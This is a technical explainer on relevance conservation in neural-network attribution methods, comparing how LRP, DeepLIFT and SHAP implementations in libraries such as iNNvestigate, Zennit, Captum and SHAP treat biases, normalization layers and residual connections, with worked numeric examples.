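In 2024, a GitHub user filed a bug report, number 327, about missing relevance. Shreyas911, in *[BUG] Relevances not conserved in A1B0, W2, Bounded*, found that three of the library's rules did not conserve relevance from layer to layer. W2 divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, and Bounded is a rule for inputs with a known range, such as pixels. For A1B0, Shreyas911 reproduced the library's scores exactly with a formula that has no bias in the numerator and one bias in the denominator. For a unit with two inputs and positive activations, this is

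Ri = xi·wi⁺ / (x1·w1⁺ + x2·w2⁺ + b⁺) · R

where the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. Shreyas911 argued that conservation requires 2b⁺ in the denominator, one bias for each input. (The report writes the positive part as np.max(…, 0). In NumPy, the second argument of that function selects an axis, so code meant to do this should use np.maximum.)

Hidden unit 2 of the example network is a good test, because it has a positive bias. Its relevance is 2, its positive input contribution is 2 from x1, and its bias is 1:

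| Version | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bias in the denominator (the library's A1B0) | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Two biases in the denominator | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two in the denominator, one in each numerator | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| No bias anywhere (A1B0-IB) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Doubling the bias in the denominator alone increases the loss of relevance. It restores the sum only if each numerator also gets a bias. Shreyas911's own conserving version presumably does this, since the report describes the library's formula as the one "without bias in the numerator". That calculation still treats the bias as 2 when it is 1. Adding half the bias to each numerator would conserve relevance with the original denominator, and would give 1.67 and 0.33. Both changes assign positive relevance to x2, although x2 lowers this unit's output.

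The report calculates the lost relevance correctly but is probably wrong to call the loss a bug, because Bach and colleagues' formula for separating positive and negative contributions also includes the bias in the sums without assigning its share to any input. A user who wants the full sum can choose A1B0-IB.

Shreyas911 also tried that rule and found that it conserved relevance better, but not to machine precision. The formula for A1B0-IB can lose relevance only through a stabilizer or at a unit that receives no positive contribution from any input. Rounding could also explain a tiny gap, since Keras normally calculates with about seven significant digits and NumPy with about sixteen. The report doesn't give the size of the gap, which would help distinguish these causes. It also contains no formulas for W2 and Bounded.

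The maintainers do not appear to have answered the report. A copy of its GitHub page shows no replies, no assignee, and a label meaning that it still needs assessment. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / albermax/innvestigate issues and pull requests*, a list from about a month after Shreyas911 filed the report, also shows it as open and without comments. The lack of a reply is weak evidence of whether the maintainers agree with the report. The same list includes a report titled "Bug in LRP alpha-beta rule" that had been open for almost three years, and Ecosyste.ms counted 61 open issues in September 2025, five months after the last change to the code.

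### An LSTM program that gives up the sum

In Leila Arras and colleagues' LRP code for LSTMs, the setting `bias_factor` controls whether the inputs receive the bias's share. At 1, the code spreads each bias evenly over the inputs of its unit so that users can check exact conservation when debugging. At 0, the recommended value, the bias stays in the denominator but its share reaches no input. For the example network, these descriptions imply scores of (5.5, 2.5) at 1 and (6, 3) at 0.

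The recommended setting therefore gives scores whose sum differs from the output by 1, although the same program has a setting that matches the output exactly. Giving up the exact sum makes sense here because splitting the bias evenly also assigns relevance to inputs that had no effect. In a text model, a word's relevance is the sum over all the numbers that represent it. With bias_factor at 0, a word whose numbers contributed nothing gets zero relevance. With bias_factor at 1, it would still receive part of the bias from every unit it feeds into, and a reader of the heatmap couldn't distinguish this from evidence.

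The check is still worth running, because if the scores at 1 don't sum to the output, the backward pass contains a mistake that probably affects the scores at 0 as well. The zero_params check suggested above serves the same purpose, but this one uses the full weighted sum as the denominator, which is safer.

In later work on language models, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) evaluate explanations without relying on the sum of the relevances. In their test sentences, a model has to choose between two forms of a verb, such as singular and plural, and they explain the difference between the model's scores for the two forms. For methods like LRP, the relevances of the words sum to this difference, but Arras and colleagues judge a heatmap by whether the relevance falls on the verb's subject, which determines the right form.

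### RelevancePropagation.jl

RelevancePropagation.jl is a Julia package. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* gives a formula for each of the package's rules, which makes the treatment of the bias easier to find than in the Python libraries. The ZeroRule is LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator, so it gives (6, 3). The EpsilonRule adds a stabilizer, which is 0.000001 by default.

Both are cases of a general formula in Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*:

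Ri = Σj ρ(wij)·ai / (ε + Σk ρ(wkj)·ak + ρ(bj)) · Rj

The function ρ leaves the parameters unchanged in the basic rule and enlarges the positive ones in the GammaRule. Since ρ applies to biases as well as weights, the GammaRule also enlarges positive biases. With the default γ of 0.25, the bias of hidden unit 2 becomes 1.25, and that of hidden unit 1 stays at −1. The scores are the same as Zennit's, 5.57 and 3.02.

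None of the documented rules has an argument for dropping the bias. To drop it, a user can write a new rule, using the package's functions for changing the inputs and denominators, or replace the whole calculation for a layer. Like the examples for Zennit, the package starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen output, so the basic scores are 0.75 and 0.375. Julia-XAI's *API Reference* describes an option that replaces the 1 with the output's actual value, which brings the scores back to 6 and 3.

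Several rules for the first layer conserve relevance even in networks with biases. The WSquareRule, the counterpart of iNNvestigate's W2, has only squared weights in its denominator. In the example, hidden unit 1 has squared weights of 1 and 4, so x1 gets 1.2 of its relevance and x2 gets 4.8. Hidden unit 2 has squared weights of 1 and 1, so each input gets 1. The scores are (2.2, 5.8), which sum to 8. The FlatRule ignores both weights and biases and divides each unit's relevance equally among the inputs, which gives (4, 4).

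The ZBoxRule, the counterpart of Bounded, reaches the exact sum by a less obvious route. It needs a lowest value l and a highest value h for each input, and it replaces each contribution wij·ai with

wij·ai − wij⁺·li − wij⁻·hi

The denominator is the full weighted sum minus the same two terms, and it treats the bias in the same way:

bj − bj⁺ − bj⁻ = 0

A number's positive and negative parts add up to the number itself, so the bias cancels, much as it does in DeepLIFT. If both inputs in the example range from 0 to 2, the contributions to hidden unit 1 are 2 and 2, and those to hidden unit 2 are 2 and −1 + 2 = 1. The scores are 4.33 and 3.67, which sum to 8. An implementation that follows this formula loses relevance only through its stabilizer, so Shreyas911's loss under iNNvestigate's Bounded rule must come from something else, such as a different handling of the bias.

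Rules with the same name can treat the bias differently in different libraries. According to Zennit's documentation, its Flat rule sets "all parameters" to one and, by default, sets none to zero. Taken literally, this includes the bias, which would then receive a third of each unit's relevance in the example. The inputs would get 2.67 each, summing to 5.33 instead of 8. Passing `zero_params='bias'` would reproduce the Julia result.

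One of the Julia formulas seems to contain a slip in notation. For the AlphaBetaRule and ZPlusRule, the positive part of the denominator reads

Σk (wkj·ak + bj)⁺

which adds the bias once for every input. Hidden unit 1 has contributions of 2 and 2 and a bias of −1, so this sum is 1 + 1 = 2, when its positive contributions actually sum to 4. With 2 as the denominator, ZPlus would give each input 6, twice what the unit has to distribute between them. With a positive bias and positive contributions, the formula instead has the denominator that Shreyas911 expected, without the matching biases in the numerators. The intended formula almost certainly counts the bias once, outside the sum over inputs, but a programmer who copied the printed version would get wrong scores.

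### innsight

Koenen and Wright's *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* presents innsight as the first R package for attribution methods on neural networks. The package can explain models from several R packages for deep learning. Its manual page, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, describes LRP as a decomposition of the output into the relevances of the inputs, and explicitly notes that this is generally an approximation because the bias vector absorbs some relevance.

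In the example network, however, the biases add relevance, and the default rule, which innsight calls "simple", gives 6 and 3.

The package also offers "epsilon" and "alpha_beta", and users can choose a different rule for each type of layer. None of the documented arguments removes the bias. The default epsilon is 0.01, ten thousand times as large as in Zennit and RelevancePropagation.jl. In the example, using the epsilon rule in both layers gives scores of 5.97 and 2.99, which lowers their sum only slightly, from 9 to 8.96. In a network with weighted sums of around 0.01, the stabilizer would absorb about half of each unit's relevance.

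The default for "alpha_beta" is a single number, 0.5, while Zennit and RelevancePropagation.jl default to α = 2 and β = 1. If the number is α, as the name of the rule suggests, each unit sends half of its relevance to its positive contributions and half to its negative ones, both with a plus sign. Hidden unit 2 would then give x2 a relevance of +1, even though x2 lowers that unit's value. Someone who compares results across libraries should set this parameter explicitly. Setting it to 1 gives the positive-only rule, in which x2 gets no relevance from hidden unit 2.

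### Defaults and options compared

The next table uses the basic rule in both layers, except in the A1B0 row, where the hidden layer uses A1B0. None of the scores comes from running a library on the example network. Shreyas911 ran iNNvestigate's A1B0 on another network, and the output matched the formula used for the default scores in the A1B0 row.

| Library | Default | Scores | Sum | Option | Scores | Sum | Derived from |
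|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | Bias in the denominator | (6, 3) | 9 | zero_params='bias' | (7, 1) | 8 | Code |
| iNNvestigate, Z | Bias in the denominator | (6, 3) | 9 | IgnoreBias version | (7, 1) | 8 | Rule definitions |
| iNNvestigate, A1B0 | Positive bias in the denominator | (4.33, 3) | 7.33 | IgnoreBias version | (5, 3) | 8 | Formula in report 327; rule definition for the option |
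| LSTM code | bias_factor = 0 | (6, 3) | 9 | bias_factor = 1 | (5.5, 2.5) | 8 | Description of the setting, not the code |
| RelevancePropagation.jl | Bias in the denominator | (6, 3) | 9 | None built in | – | – | Documented formula |
| innsight | Bias absorbs relevance | (6, 3) | 9 | None documented | – | – | Manual page |

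## Captum and SHAP: checking the sum

Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, and SHAP, a library for the Shapley-based methods of the same name, can automatically compare the sum of the scores with its target. Captum returns the gap, which it calls the convergence delta, if the user requests it. SHAP's explainer for neural networks, DeepExplainer, checks the sum by default. The meaning of a gap depends on the method, because the targets differ. The scores below are again hand calculations from code and documentation, not the output of the programs.

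### Captum's LRP

For LRP, Captum computes

delta = f(x) − sum of the relevances

According to Captum's *LRP* documentation page, the delta should be zero, but rules with an epsilon absorb relevance and make it nonzero. The page doesn't mention biases.

By default, Captum applies EpsilonRule to fully connected and convolutional layers. If this rule keeps the bias in the denominator, as LRP-0 does, and epsilon is negligible, the example network's scores are 6 and 3, and the delta is 8 − 9 = −1. Epsilon can't explain this negative delta, because a larger epsilon would shrink the relevance that each hidden unit passes on. Both units have positive relevance here, so that would raise the delta. Someone who relied on the documentation would still start by adjusting epsilon.

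A delta of zero doesn't show that the biases took nothing, either, because their shares can cancel.

Some rules have a `set_bias_to_zero` option, which does the same thing as Zennit's `zero_params='bias'`. In the example, removing the biases changes the delta from 0.67 to 0 with the positive-only rule in the hidden layer, and from −1 to 0 with the basic rule. As in Zennit, the basic rule's scores can then become very large.

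Some rules change a layer's weights before relevance passes through it. Captum first runs the network to record the output and changes each layer only after that layer has run. The delta therefore uses the original prediction, whichever rule the user picks.

The documentation and the code disagree about the scale of the scores. According to the documentation, the relevances sum to one, and users who want to compare them with other methods have to multiply them by the output. Captum's code already does this multiplication. On the example, the normalized relevances are 0.75 and 0.375, and the code multiplies them by 8 and returns 6 and 3. A user who follows the documentation and multiplies again gets 48 and 24. The delta doesn't reveal the mistake, because Captum computes it before the user touches the scores. (Because of the biases, the normalized relevances don't sum to one here anyway.)

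Captum's LRP stops with an error if it meets a type of layer that has no rule, such as a sigmoid. This prevents some wrong sums, but it works only for layers that exist as separate objects in the program. Additions are a likely source of error because most programmers write a skip connection with an ordinary plus sign instead of Captum's addition layer, which has its own rule. PyTorch's gradient for an addition sends the full incoming value to both branches. If the branches contribute 3 and 5 to a total of 8, each would receive a relevance of 8, and the delta would be −8 even in a network with no biases.

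### Captum's DeepLift

For DeepLIFT, Captum compares the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′). The reference x′ is all zeros unless the user supplies another. In the example, the scores are 5 and 2 and f(x) − f(x′) is 8 − 1 = 7, so the delta is 0. The biases can't cause a gap by themselves, because they cancel at every weighted sum.

The comparison makes sense only if each score is a multiplier times the change in its input, which is the default. With `multiply_by_inputs=False`, Captum returns only the multipliers, 2.5 and 2. They sum to 4.5, so the delta shows a gap of 2.5 even though the program has made no error.

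Users also run into trouble when they compare the scores with the output themselves. In *IG & KernelShap do not add up to prediction?*, a question on the PyTorch forum, a user reports that integrated gradients and SHAP scores for a complicated model don't add up to the model's output but can be rescaled so that they do, and wonders whether the baseline is wrong. The post doesn't give enough detail to settle the cause, but the simplest explanation is that the scores aren't supposed to add up to the output. On the example network, rescaling 5 and 2 to a total of 8 gives 5.71 and 2.29. This divides f(x′) = 1 between the two features, although the bias of hidden unit 2 produced it. Any scores with a nonzero sum can be rescaled to match the output, so a match after rescaling isn't evidence that the scores are right.

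### Functions that the hooks missed

A PyTorch programmer can apply a ReLU with a module, `nn.ReLU`, or a function, `torch.relu`. The network's predictions are the same either way, but the choice used to affect DeepLIFT.

Captum runs the input and the reference through the network together, as two halves of one batch. Hooks on the activation modules record each unit's weighted sum z and activation a in both halves. During the backward pass, the hooks replace the slope of the activation function with Δa / Δz, the ratio of the differences between the halves, or keep the slope if Δz is smaller than a threshold (10⁻¹⁰ by default). If the network applies an activation through a function call, Captum has no module to hook, so PyTorch's ordinary slope stays in place and the method becomes gradient times input at that point.

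If the example network calls `torch.relu`, the older approach gives 6 and 3 instead of 5 and 2, so the sum is 9 when the target is 7. This gap depends on the biases. Without biases, and with an all-zero reference, the ordinary gradient gives the right total in any ReLU network, so a programmer who tested the code on a bias-free network would see a delta of zero and conclude that it worked.

The 2026 version of Captum's source intercepts many function calls as well and applies DeepLIFT rules to them. The next table compares the ordinary gradient with these rules. The first row uses the whole example network, and the others use single operations:

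| Operation | Change in output | Total from ordinary gradient | Total from Captum's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network with `torch.relu`, (0, 0) to (2, 1) | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| exp(x), 0 to 1 | 1.72 | 2.72 | 1.72 |
| u·v, (1, 2) to (3, 5) | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| max(a, b), (0, 1) to (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| x³, 0 to 2 | 8 | 24 | 24 |

The exponential is handled like an activation function. As x rises from 0 to 1, its output rises from 1 to 2.72, so the multiplier is 1.72/1, while the slope at x = 1 is 2.72.

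The last row shows that the list of functions is incomplete. It includes squares, sigmoids, tanh, GELU and clipping, among others, but not cubes or logarithms. Captum uses ordinary gradients for those missing functions, so the sum can be wrong even without a bias.

For max-pooling, Captum assigns a rise in the output to the unit with the largest value on the input, and a fall to the unit with the largest value on the reference. With the numbers in the table, the output rises by 2, so the first unit gets 2 and the second gets 0. If a program calls `torch.maximum` on two separate signals, Captum uses the symmetric split explained below for products, which gives 2.5 and −0.5. Rewriting the maximum as b + ReLU(a − b) gave 2.25 and −0.25 earlier, and all three pairs sum to 2.

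### Products and matrix multiplication

For a product of two signals, u·v, Captum splits the change symmetrically:

share of u = ½·[(u·v′ − u′·v′) + (u·v − u′·v)]

share of v = ½·[(u′·v − u′·v′) + (u·v − u·v′)]

The first difference in each formula is the effect of changing one factor while the other is still at its reference value. The second is the effect of changing that factor after the other has changed. The rule averages the two differences.

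Suppose u goes from 1 to 3 and v goes from 2 to 5. The product goes from 2 to 15. The two mixed products are u·v′ = 6 and u′·v = 5, so

share of u = ½·[(6 − 2) + (15 − 5)] = ½·(4 + 10) = 7

share of v = ½·[(5 − 2) + (15 − 6)] = ½·(3 + 9) = 6

The shares sum to 13, the change in the product. The ordinary gradient multiplies the change of 2 in u by v = 5 and the change of 3 in v by u = 3, which gives 10 + 9 = 19. This total counts twice the part of the change that comes from u and v changing together.

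Dividing the shares by the changes gives multipliers of 7/2 = 3.5 for u and 6/3 = 2 for v. Each multiplier is the average of the other factor's two values, (2 + 5)/2 for u and (1 + 3)/2 for v. The rule therefore matches the product rule from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper. According to a comment in Captum's code, SHAP's DeepExplainer uses this split. The code extends the split to division, where the mixed terms are u/v′ and u′/v.

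Matrix multiplication works the same way. If one matrix contains fixed weights, the operation is linear and needs no special rule. If both matrices A and B depend on the input, each receives a multiplier based on the average of the other's actual and reference values. The total is exact because

A·B − A′·B′ = ΔA·(B + B′)/2 + (A + A′)/2·ΔB

The mixed terms cancel when you multiply out the right-hand side. For 1×1 matrices, the numbers above give 2·3.5 + 2·3 = 13.

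These rules help with a gated recurrent network only if Captum can access the operations inside it. According to the documentation in the source, DeepLift can't access the sigmoids and tanhs inside PyTorch's built-in LSTMs. The documentation suggests building a custom LSTM from separate operations instead.

### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of class scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Programs usually subtract the largest score from all of them first, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer. When a network calls softmax as a function, Captum breaks it into subtraction, exponential, sum and division. Each of the last three either follows the rules above or is linear.

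The rule for the subtraction is less sound. Each shifted score depends on both the matching original score and the largest score, but the rule treats it as if it depended only on the matching one. It uses the ratio of the changes in the shifted and original scores as the multiplier.

Suppose two classes have scores of (0, 0) on the reference and (2, 0.1) on the input. The probability of class 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.87, mainly because its own score rose by 2. After the subtraction, the scores are (0, 0) on the reference and (0, −1.9) on the input. The first shifted score doesn't change, so its multiplier is zero. The second changes by −1.9 while the original score changes by 0.1, so its multiplier is −19. The rule then assigns the entire increase of 0.37 to the score of class 2, even though the small rise in that score slightly lowered the probability of class 1.

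The convergence delta is zero in this example even though the attribution is backward. If the score of class 2 had stayed at exactly 0, the delta would have shown a problem. The score's change would be 0, and multiplying it by any multiplier would still give 0, so neither score would receive any attribution and the whole rise of 0.38 would be left unattributed. Neither case involves a bias. Users can avoid the problem by explaining the score before the softmax, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

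### SHAP's target

SHAP's DeepExplainer also builds on DeepLIFT, but it compares the input with a set of background samples instead of a single reference. According to SHAP's documentation, the scores sum to

f(x) − average of f over the background samples

With (0, 0) and (1, 1) as background samples for the example network, DeepLIFT gives scores of (5, 2) and (3, 0). Their average is (4, 1), which sums to 5. The outputs on the two samples are 1 and 5, which average 3, so the target is 8 − 3 = 5.

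A single reference halfway between the samples would change the target to 6, because the network outputs 2 at (0.5, 0.5), not 3. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) criticizes the original version of this method for using a single reference, and gives a theoretical justification for explanations relative to a background distribution.

Captum's version, DeepLiftShap, averages the scores in the same way but returns a separate delta for every pair of input and background sample. The separate deltas are more informative than their average, in which a gap of +1 for one sample could cancel a gap of −1 for another.

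SHAP's documentation advises using 100 to 1,000 background samples. With too few, the average output over the background is a poor estimate of the average over the whole dataset. The scores can still add up exactly to the target, because both are computed from the same samples. A user therefore can't detect that the background is too small by checking the sum.

### What makes SHAP's check fail

SHAP's `check_additivity` argument, which is on by default, tests whether the scores sum to their target. The DeepExplainer page lists the argument without describing it. An April 2024 bug report on SHAP's public issue tracker is about TensorFlow explanations that "do not sum up to the model's output". The scores should sum to that output only after the average background output is added to them.

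Computers round their results, so such a check needs a tolerance. Choosing one is awkward because outputs come in different units. A gap of 0.01 is negligible for an insurance premium in dollars, but it is half the total when the attributions should sum to a 0.02 rise in probability. A fixed tolerance will therefore be too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

**Unsupported operations.** One report from April 2024 concerns the warning "unrecognized nn.Module: Chomp1d". In *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a forum user gets the same warning for Flatten and AdaptiveMaxPool2d. Flatten only rearranges numbers, and a module called Chomp1d usually just cuts padding off a sequence, so the ordinary gradient is exact for both. The warning is more serious for AdaptiveMaxPool2d, which takes maximums, because the ordinary gradient can give the wrong total.

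SHAP's PyTorch version added support for the modules SELU, a nonlinear activation, in May 2024, Identity in June 2025 and Flatten in October 2025, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Only SELU support should affect any sums, since Identity returns its input unchanged.

Biases matter less here than with Captum's all-zero reference. Background samples usually come from real data, so a ReLU can be on for the input and off for a sample even in a network without biases. In the example network without its biases, the output falls from 10 on a background sample of (1, 2) to 9 on an input of (2, 1), a change of −1. If the ReLUs had no rule, the gradient at the input, (3, 3), would give scores of 3 and −3, which sum to 0 rather than −1.

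Programmers often create one ReLU module and call it after several layers. This doesn't affect predictions, because a ReLU has no weights. But Captum's hooks store only one input and one output per module, so each call overwrites the values from the previous one. During the backward pass, the hook uses the values stored for the last call and deletes them, which leaves none for the call before it. Captum then stops with an error message that each module should be used only once. Creating a separate ReLU for each place avoids the error.

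The fastai user's program also stopped with an error, because a SHAP hook had changed the size of a value. A reused module could cause this if the hook applied numbers from one layer to a layer of another size, but the unsupported pooling module could also be the cause. Biases cause neither error. In both libraries the program fails before it returns any scores, so there is no sum to check.

**Numerical precision.** In June 2024, SHAP fixed a problem with models trained partly in float16, a 16-bit number format. Between 512 and 1,024, float16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so a premium of $900.30 becomes $900.50. Gaps of that size come from rounding, not from the attribution rules. A March 2025 release fixed an issue with tight tolerances in the additivity check, and a failure of the check caused by overflow in 32-bit unsigned integers, which wrap around when a result is out of range.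 It is unclear from the release notes which of SHAP's explainers these two fixes concern.

An XGBoost model adds a constant called `base_score` to the summed outputs of its decision trees, much as a neural network adds a bias. A model with several classes can have a different constant for each class. SHAP's May 2026 release corrected how its GPU explainer for tree models handles these constants. Before that, the totals for such models could be off by a constant.

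When an explainer leaves a model's constant term out of the average output, the error is easy to recognize because the sum is off by the same amount for every input. Suppose the trees contribute 2 on average and 5 for the input, and the constant is 1. The output is 6, the average output is 3, and the scores correctly sum to 3. Without the constant, the explainer reports 2 as the starting point, and 2 + 3 is 1 less than the output. A missing rule for an activation function instead produces a gap that changes from one input to the next.

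### Turning the check off

Users who get an error from SHAP can pass `check_additivity=False`, which makes it return the same scores without comparing their sum with the target. This is reasonable if the difference between them comes from rounding. But the setting also lets through scores computed with operations that SHAP has no rule for, and the result doesn't show which case applies.

Someone who turns the check off can still compute the gap by hand, as the model's output on the input minus its average output on the background samples minus the sum of the scores. The gap is best compared with the individual scores as well as the total, since positive and negative scores can cancel and leave a small total. Repeating the calculation for several inputs can show whether the gap is constant, and repeating it in higher precision can show whether the gap disappears.

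In the example network, with (0, 0) as the only reference and no rule for ReLU, the program would return 6 for x1 and 3 for x2 instead of 5 and 2. Rescaling the total from 9 to 7 would not recover the correct scores, because the score of x1 is 20% too high and that of x2 is 50% too high.

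## Normalization and attention layers

A network can fail to conserve relevance even if every parameter called a bias is zero. Batch normalization subtracts a stored average from each weighted sum, and softmax returns positive numbers even when all its inputs are zero. Both introduce constants that an option such as `zero_params='bias'` doesn't remove. Layer normalization can make gradient times input sum to zero regardless of the layer's output.

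### Merging batch normalization

Many image networks use batch normalization to keep their internal numbers in a stable range during training. Once training is over, the layer applies the same fixed formula to every input. For a weighted sum z, it computes

y = s·(z − μ) / √(v + ε) + c

Here μ and v are a mean and a variance saved during training, and s and c are a learned scale and shift. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and is part of the network, unlike LRP's stabilizer.

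Let k stand for s / √(v + ε). Substituting z = w·x + b gives

y = (k·w)·x + k·(b − μ) + c

The two layers are therefore equivalent to a single linear layer with weight k·w and bias k·(b − μ) + c. Even if b and c are zero, this layer has a bias of −k·μ.

Suppose z = 2x, the mean is 4, the variance, scale and shift are all 1, and ε is negligible. At x = 3, z is 6 and the output is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. The merged layer is 2x − 3. LRP has a relevance of 3 to pass back, and the score of x depends on what happens to the constants:

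| Treatment | Score of x |
|---|---|
| Merged bias kept in the denominator | (6/3)·3 = 6 |
| Merged bias ignored | (6/6)·3 = 3 |
| Layers left separate, only the shift set to zero | (6/2)·3 = 9 |

Only the middle row conserves relevance. In the last row, the denominator is 6 − 4 = 2 because it still includes the mean. This mistake is easy to make in PyTorch, which stores the shift as `bias` and the mean as `running_mean`. It can also produce very large scores. At x = 2.1, the output is 1.2 but the denominator is 0.2, so x gets a score of 25.2.

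Merging before attribution is an example of canonization, described earlier. It doesn't change the results of gradients or integrated gradients. It also doesn't change the results of LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network if the constants stay in the denominators. Merging matters when a user wants to drop the constants, or uses a rule that separates positive and negative contributions. A negative scale reverses the sign of every weight in the merged layer, so a rule of this kind can sort the contributions differently before and after merging.

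If batch normalization comes before the linear layer, the shift and mean pass through that layer's weights and become part of its bias. Convolutions complicate this because they usually pad the edges of an image with zeros. The padding doesn't go through batch normalization, so the merged bias is different at the edges. *Densenet canonizations* (Yolcu, 2022), a proposed change to Zennit, handles this by adding a map of biases instead of one number per channel. It also sets the ε of each merged batch-normalization layer to zero. Otherwise the emptied layer would still divide by √(1 + ε) and slightly change the network's output.

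DenseNets are harder to rewrite, because they have a ReLU between the batch normalization and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, solve this by swapping the first two operations. They replace ReLU with a version that has a threshold at the point where batch normalization outputs zero. In the example above, batch normalization computes z − 3, so the threshold is 3. The new function leaves z = 5 alone and raises z = 1 to 3, and batch normalization then turns these into 2 and 0, as before. An inactive unit now outputs 3 instead of 0, however, so the next layer can assign relevance to it. (For a negative scale, the paper's formula leaves z alone when it is below minus the threshold. The condition should be that z is below the threshold itself.)

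### Does merging improve the heatmaps?

*Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) had reported benefits for two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues extended the test to four pretrained classifiers, using up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They produced heatmaps with Zennit before and after merging and scored them on six measures.

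The next table shows two of these measures. To measure faithfulness, they blurred parts of each image, most relevant first, and recorded how far the class score fell on average. The other measure is the share of relevance inside a box drawn around the object. Epsilon-plus is a preset that combines the epsilon rule with the positive-only rule. Each cell gives the value before and after merging, and higher is better.

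| Network | α = 2, β = 1: faithfulness | α = 2, β = 1: inside the box | Epsilon-plus: faithfulness | Epsilon-plus: inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

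Faithfulness improved most for DenseNet. Its heatmaps also became much more stable under small changes to the image, with average sensitivity under epsilon-plus falling from 0.63 to 0.19. On ResNet, merging moved more relevance onto the object but did not change faithfulness.

With α = 2 and β = 1, merging made EfficientNet's scores worse. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this rule is a poor choice for EfficientNets, but before merging it scored at least as well as epsilon-plus on both measures in the table, so the merging must be part of the reason. They conclude that canonization is an extra option that does not always improve results.

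Merging can also change which LRP settings work best. In a search over 2,592 combinations of γ values on VGG-13, half of them with merging, the most faithful γ for the early layers depended heavily on whether the network had been merged. A user who tunes LRP on the original network may therefore need to tune it again after merging.

None of the six measures compares the sum of the scores with the output, so these results concern the heatmaps and not additivity. Merging doesn't guarantee a correct sum in practice. A Zennit user reported that the batch-normalization layers of ResNet18 seemed to leak attribution even with `zero_params='bias'`. The problem appeared after a change that let users compute gradients for a network's parameters while canonization was active. The user didn't report the size of the leak or its cause.

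### Splitting relevance at residual connections

The addition at the end of a ResNet's skip connection has no bias term, but LRP still needs a rule for dividing relevance between the skip connection and the block it bypasses. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida et al., 2024) tries two rules. Symmetric splitting gives each path half the relevance, and ratio-based splitting divides it in proportion to the absolute values of the paths' outputs.

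Suppose the skip connection supplies 5 and the block supplies −3, so the total is 2, and the relevance is also 2:

| Rule | Skip connection | Block |
|---|---|---|
| LRP's basic rule | 5 | −3 |
| Symmetric | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio-based | 1.25 | 0.75 |

All three rules conserve relevance. Ratio-based splitting can't produce very large shares when the two paths nearly cancel, but it gives the block positive relevance even when the block lowers the total.

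In the other layers, Otsuki and colleagues use the positive-only rule without biases, and they pass relevance through batch normalization unchanged. In the earlier example, this gives x a score of 3, the same as ignoring the merged bias. If the batch normalization scale is negative, though, the positive-only rule would select the weights that lower the final output, because it uses the signs the weights have before batch normalization reverses them.

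Otsuki and colleagues summed the attributions for 100 ImageNet images at the input, the first residual block and the last residual block of a ResNet50. The sum matched the predicted probability every time. This is good evidence that they programmed the rules correctly, but any rules that leave out the constants and divide the rest completely would pass the same check.

They also ran two tests on each image. In the first, they added pixels to a blank image in order of relevance, and in the second, they removed pixels from the original in the same order. The score was the average probability in the first test minus the average in the second. On 1,000 ImageNet images, their method scored 54.5%. Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses the last convolutional layer, scored 37.1%, and the LRP baseline scored 1.1%. On a set of bird photographs, their method scored 58.2% and the best alternative scored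 45.7%.

Part of this advantage comes from rounding, which has nothing to do with conservation. Otsuki and colleagues round each heatmap to eight levels because the raw relevance tends to concentrate on irrelevant spots. Without rounding, one version of the method fell from 51.0% to 37.6%, about the same as Grad-CAM. Replacing ratio-based with symmetric splitting in the full method lowered the score only from 54.5% to 51.7%. Rounded scores generally no longer sum to the output, so someone who needs amounts should use the unrounded relevance.

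### Layer normalization

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. Layer normalization subtracts the list's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation:

yi = (xi − mean) / √(variance + ε)

A learned scale and shift usually follow. The mean and variance change with every input, so the layer can't be merged into a linear layer as batch normalization can.

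Doubling every number in the list doubles both the numerator and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same if ε is negligible. The same is true for any other positive factor, so the output has zero slope as the inputs are scaled together. This slope is the sum of xi · ∂f/∂xi, by the argument used earlier for homogeneous functions, so gradient times input sums to zero whatever the output is.

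For the list (3, 2, 1), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the first output is 1/0.82 = 1.22. Its scores are

| Method | x1 = 3 | x2 = 2 | x3 = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.61 | −0.82 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Standard deviation held fixed | 2.45 | −0.82 | −0.41 | 1.22 |

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the share of relevance that passes through the layer is ε / (variance + ε). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001, that is about one millionth. They propose the remedy in the second row, which treats the standard deviation as a constant. The layer is then linear, because it only subtracts an average and multiplies by a fixed number. A learned shift, if the layer has one, still acts as a bias.

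In PyTorch, a programmer can do this by calling `detach()` on the standard deviation, so that PyTorch treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The network's predictions stay the same, and gradient times input then gives the LRP scores without a special backward pass.

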